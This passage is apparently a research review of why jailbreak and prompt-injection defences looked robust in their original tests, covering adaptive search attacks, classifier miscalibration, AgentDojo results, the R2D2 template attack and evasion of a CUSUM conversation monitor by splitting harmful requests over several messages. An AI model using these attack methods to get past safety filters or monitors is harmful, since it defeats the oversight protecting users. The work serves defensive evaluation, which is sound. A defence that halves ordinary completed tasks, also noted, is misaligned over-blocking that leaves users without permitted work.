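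Researchers can also separate the causes by experiment, changing the search while keeping the set of allowed edits fixed. If the success rate rises, the earlier search was too weak. If the new search finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search isn't working. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports such a case. The PISmith attack was supposed to learn from its successes, but its reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence. The paper doesn't count this as robustness, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It limits its claim to injections written without reference to the defended model.

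### When an attack loses its signal

An attack's search can fail because the classifier's confidence scores don't guide it. Attacks such as TextFooler try a change, check how far the classifier's confidence has fallen, and use the result to decide what to change next. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that badly distorted confidence can disrupt this process and make a classifier look robust.

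A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. If l_c is the score for label c, the formula is

**P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T), summed over every label i,**

where T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Changing T never changes which label wins. A very low temperature, though, pushes the winner's confidence close to 100 percent on almost every text.

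Suppose two labels have scores of 3 and 1, and deleting a word lowers the first score to 2.5. At a temperature of 1, the classifier's confidence in the first label falls from 88.1 to 81.8 percent, a clear sign that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.1, confidence falls by about 0.00003 percentage points, which can easily be lost in rounding.

Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of an ordinary classifier for single-sentence film reviews, then attacked it. They also tested DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that other researchers had developed for images. The table shows accuracy.

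| Classifier | Unaltered text | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| The same, attacks recalibrated | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same, attacks recalibrated | 87.9% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

The classifiers in the first two rows agree on the label of every possible text, so they are equally robust. The second row scores 37 to 46 points higher only because the attacks failed to find mistakes that were still there.

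To recalibrate an attack, the attacker collects the classifier's raw scores on some labelled texts and finds the temperature that best matches its confidence to the labels. The attacker then runs the attack on a copy of the classifier with that temperature and tries the resulting texts on the original. The permitted edits are the same as in an attack run directly on the original, so weak search explains the whole difference in success between the two.

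The DDi-AT result is more worrying because the misleading result was unintentional. A gradient-rescaling step in its training made the classifier extremely overconfident. The classifier then seemed about three times as robust as an ordinary one, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared under recalibrated attacks. Adding the same step to two other adversarial training methods had the same effect.

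Raina and colleagues also found that training at a temperature of 200 produced a real improvement. It raised accuracy under recalibrated attacks from 18.8 to 26.8 percent for TextFooler and from 21.1 to 35.2 percent for DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point. These gains are much smaller than the illusory ones. The study covers only fairly small text classifiers, and recalibration requires access to the raw scores. PISmith's reward of zero could reflect a similar problem in a chatbot, since an attack that gets the same score for every attempt cannot improve.

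### Twelve defences that failed

For chatbots, the main evidence of weak testing comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

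The three automated attacks in "The Attacker Moves Second" all repeat the same loop. They propose texts, score the system's responses, keep the most promising texts and revise them. The first uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. The second keeps a pool of promising injections and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them, using up to 800 queries per task. The third is GCG, which was run against only one defence. The paper also reports a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

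Eight of the defences can be compared on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar while an attacker plants text in the data it reads. The table compares the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made injection template with that of the search that rewrites injections. The assistant is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except MetaSecAlign, which is a separate model.

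| Defence | What it does | Fixed template | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Runs a detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Runs a detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Runs a detector | 28% | 90% |
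| PIGuard | Runs a detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the assistant again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Both columns use the same benchmark and let the same kind of attacker put any text in the same places. The search found texts that this attacker was always allowed to use, so the fixed test list explains these eight failures. Successful searches typically needed only 13 to 46 queries, so the original claims would still have failed under a modest limit on the attacker's effort.

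A fixed attack template can make even an undefended model look secure. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, AgentDojo's template never succeeded, while the search succeeded 75 percent of the time. A defence that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score in the fixed test on that model.

The remaining four defences need separate treatment, because the evidence about them is less uniform.

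StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Nasr and colleagues kept the original setup, in which the attacker tries to make the model output a particular phrase, and their reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case. Most of the successful texts imitated system-level instructions. Weak search again seems to explain why the original evaluation missed these attacks.

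**Data Sentinel** checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data. Its original evaluation included GCG and some attacks adapted to the defence, so its robustness claim more likely failed because too little effort went into the attacks than because they came from a fixed list. The new attack made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defence. That figure measures accuracy on the attacker's task, so it isn't directly comparable with the success rates for the other defences.

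RPO adds an optimised instruction meant to protect a chatbot from jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning broke it 98 percent of the time, and GCG 96 percent. One of the reinforcement learning prompts used a fictional setting, which would not be an allowed edit if the robustness claim covered only suffixes. But GCG attacks by adding a suffix, so its success rate suggests that the original search for attacks was also too weak among suffixes.

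Circuit Breakers, which changes how a model represents harmful content, failed every time against a reinforcement learning attack that can write any prompt. That result alone doesn't show whether the defence would have withstood a narrower attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports better evidence from Schwinn and Geisler, who made three modifications to the attack on word vectors from the defence's original evaluation and succeeded 100 percent of the time against both released models. Because they built on the same attack, the defence most likely withstood the original version because its search was too weak.

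The paper doesn't isolate search effort perfectly, because its attackers also knew more than the original ones. They saw the detectors' confidence scores, and the language model trained by reinforcement learning received the methods section of each defence's paper. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge mattered for MELON, which failed badly even without it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowing about the defence and 95 percent with a full description of it.

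*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial training stays brittle when its generated examples cover too few attack strategies. This is a different problem from a narrow perturbation set, because a defence can claim to resist any injected text but be trained and tested on the same few kinds.

The same paper found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50 percent of the time, well below the figures in the table above. The two results don't conflict, because the models and attacks differ, but they show why even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

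### Exceptions and other tests of prompt injection

Some defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* partly withstood attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect more attempts would raise these figures, but they didn't run them. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74 to 39 percent. Blocking that much ordinary work probably blocked some attacks as well.

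At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could try each task while the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 percent, only slightly more than the search, and two others did worse than the search.

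Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks the search produced. The attacks used familiar methods such as encoding text, switching languages and imitating system messages. The original researchers could have tried these methods too, which fits the diagnosis of weak search.

The 12 failures don't include any defences that make the assistant plan its actions before it reads untrusted data. Injected text can't add an action to such a plan, so the attack would fail automatically in most of the selected tasks. These defences work only for some tasks, because an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

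Two other studies reached similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences and bypassed each one more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A defence that used ordinary program code to check the model's answers before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result, but the task suited such a check unusually well, because a developer knows in advance what a stored secret looks like.

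### More attempts against the same system

The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on when the attacker has to stop. (This is Devina Jain, who was not part of the 2023 work on perplexity filters.) Three language models attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or approve an unsafe supplier. Each attacker faced each defender five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each.

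| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each round starts a new session in which the defender has no record of earlier rounds and the attacker controls the same part of the input. Additional rounds therefore increase the amount of search without changing the perturbation set. The success rate was still rising at round 15, when Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation.

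Attackers will inevitably succeed more often with 15 attempts than with one, so Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios to find out whether the attackers were learning or just getting lucky. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those who had 15 attempts but couldn't see this history never succeeded. Repetition alone evidently achieved little, and a test that sends a fixed list of prompts would have missed attacks that depend on the defender's earlier answers.

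One experiment replayed the texts from 62 contests in which the attack succeeded, three times against each defender. The texts worked 67.2 percent of the time against the model that the attacker had originally faced, compared with 11.8 percent against the other two. A list of old attacks can therefore make a new model look much safer than a fresh search would.

The size of the gap between the first and fifteenth rounds is partly due to how Jain and colleagues built the benchmark. They revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which would tend to exclude scenarios where attacks succeed immediately. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario have only five contests, too few to rank the models reliably. A broader scoring rule, which counts forbidden text anywhere in an answer, raises the total number of successes from 108 to 152, but some of the extra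 cases only repeat text that the attacker supplied.

### R2D2 and the choice of template

R2D2, the model trained against GCG's suffixes, failed for more than one reason. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) broke it on all 50 harmful requests they tried. Their attack puts each request into a handwritten template and adds a suffix found by random search. The search starts with 25 tokens, changes a few neighbouring ones at a time, and keeps a change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a compliant word. It can run for up to 10,000 rounds. For difficult requests, they sometimes started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

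The table compares R2D2 with Llama 2 7B, a model with ordinary safety training. The GCG figures come from earlier papers, and the one for R2D2 uses a different set of requests.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 54% | 6% |
| Standard template | 0% | 8% |
| Standard template with searched suffix | 50% | – |
| The same, starting from an earlier suffix | 100% | 12% |
| Template containing an example | – | 90% |
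| Template containing an example, with searched suffix | – | 100% |

For Llama 2, a better starting point doubled the success rate without changing what the attacker could write, so the less successful attack had not searched well enough. The same improvement hardly helped against R2D2. A different template, which includes an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate, broke R2D2. It succeeded 90 percent of the time before Andriushchenko and colleagues did any automated search, and adding a suffix found by search raised the rate to 100 percent.

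They chose the second template because R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts made up of a request and a suffix. If R2D2's robustness claim covers only short suffixes, this attack falls outside the allowed edits, and the claim may still be true. The 12 percent result doesn't refute it either, because that attack also used a template. If the claim is that R2D2 resists jailbreaks in general, both templates are allowed, and testing with GCG alone was far too narrow.

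R2D2's earlier evaluation had cast doubt on the broader claim. In that evaluation, PAIR succeeded 48 percent of the time, and a related attack called TAP succeeded 61 percent of the time. GCG's 6 percent success rate was misleading only when read without the other results.

Choosing the template was also a form of search. The template that broke R2D2 was less effective on other models, including Llama 2, so Andriushchenko and colleagues had to find out what R2D2 in particular was sensitive to. This makes it hard to separate weak search completely from a narrow set of allowed edits as reasons the robustness claim failed. Still, the experiment shows that changing the template was much more useful than using more compute to search for suffixes.

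### Proofs tested on prompts they don't cover

In an audit published in August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested how defences with a guarantee perform on prompts the guarantee doesn't cover. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Most were fluent and used methods such as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and rewording. They sent these prompts to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without each defence. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes and what results to expect if the prompts violate that assumption.

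SmoothLLM, which scrambles copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the responses, was expected to do no better than the undefended model. Erase-and-check, which removes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a filter on what remains, was expected to give the same result however many tokens it removed. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
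| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% |

The erase-and-check figure stayed at 13.16 percent whether the defence removed up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt. At the highest setting, it removed an average of 198 tokens. If the prompts had been plain requests with text added at the end, erasing more tokens should have uncovered more of those requests.

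These results don't contradict either proof, because the two guarantees generally don't cover role-play or reworded prompts. A developer who relied on either proof for protection against these prompts would have misapplied it.

The results are weaker evidence of how much protection the defences give in practice. Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, so a defence had no successful attacks to prevent there. All 80 undefended successes came from Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. On these two models together, successes rose to 87 with SmoothLLM and fell to 63 with erase-and-check. The mean over all six models hides that fall because some attacks succeeded on three of the other four models under erase-and-check.

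Erase-and-check can only block a prompt or let it through, so it can't make a model comply with a prompt it would otherwise refuse. The rise from 0 to 11 percent on DeepSeek-R1 probably came from variation between runs in the model's answers or the judge's verdicts on them. If chance can produce a difference of 11 points, the differences of a point or two between the means are not informative.

The increase from 24 to 38 percent for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is also uncertain. Pratap and colleagues plausibly suggest that scrambled text may make a model less likely to refuse. In a single comparison, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, but the audit included 30 comparisons of a model with and without a defence and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons.

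In 283 of the 1,800 erase-and-check records, every erased version of the prompt was unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. The original procedure blocks a prompt if any version is flagged. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged those versions, none of the 91 should have got through, so the audit may not have implemented the defence exactly as its designers intended.

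The attacks were not adaptive either, because the prompts were already public and the attacker didn't know which defence was in place. They still show that ordinary jailbreaks can fall outside a guarantee. But newer models may have learned to refuse well-known prompts. Someone who wrote new prompts for a particular model and defence would probably succeed more often, so the 13 percent average is not an estimate of the real risk.

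The audit also tested three defences that have no proven guarantee against jailbreaks. Semantic smoothing, which votes over rewritten copies, had a mean attack success rate of 16.00 percent, and perplexity filtering had 11.53 percent. The lowest mean was 10.66 percent, for a method that hides random words and has the model fill them in. With this method, the rate fell from 56 to 28 percent on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24 to 36 percent on Phi-4.

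The last defence in the audit watches a whole conversation and can stop it. Its original description didn't specify how to combine evidence from different messages, so Pratap and colleagues added a standard rule called CUSUM. After message i, the rule updates a running total,

**G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i),**

where ℓ_i is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation. The monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. A theorem guarantees nearly the fastest possible detection for a given rate of false alarms, but only if ℓ is positive on average once an attack begins.

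Pratap and colleagues attacked this monitor by splitting each harmful request over four messages. Most of the messages looked innocent, so the running total seldom grew. The monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak, and it raised false alarms in 15.1 percent of the others. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about ℓ didn't hold. The original paper had reported stopping 93 percent of attacks, but on different conversations and without this rule, so these results don't show that the earlier figure was wrong.

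Attacks succeeded in 42.10 percent of these conversations. This rate isn't comparable with the 13.33 percent for single prompts because the attacks were different. The audit also didn't include the same conversations without the monitor, so it doesn't show whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks.
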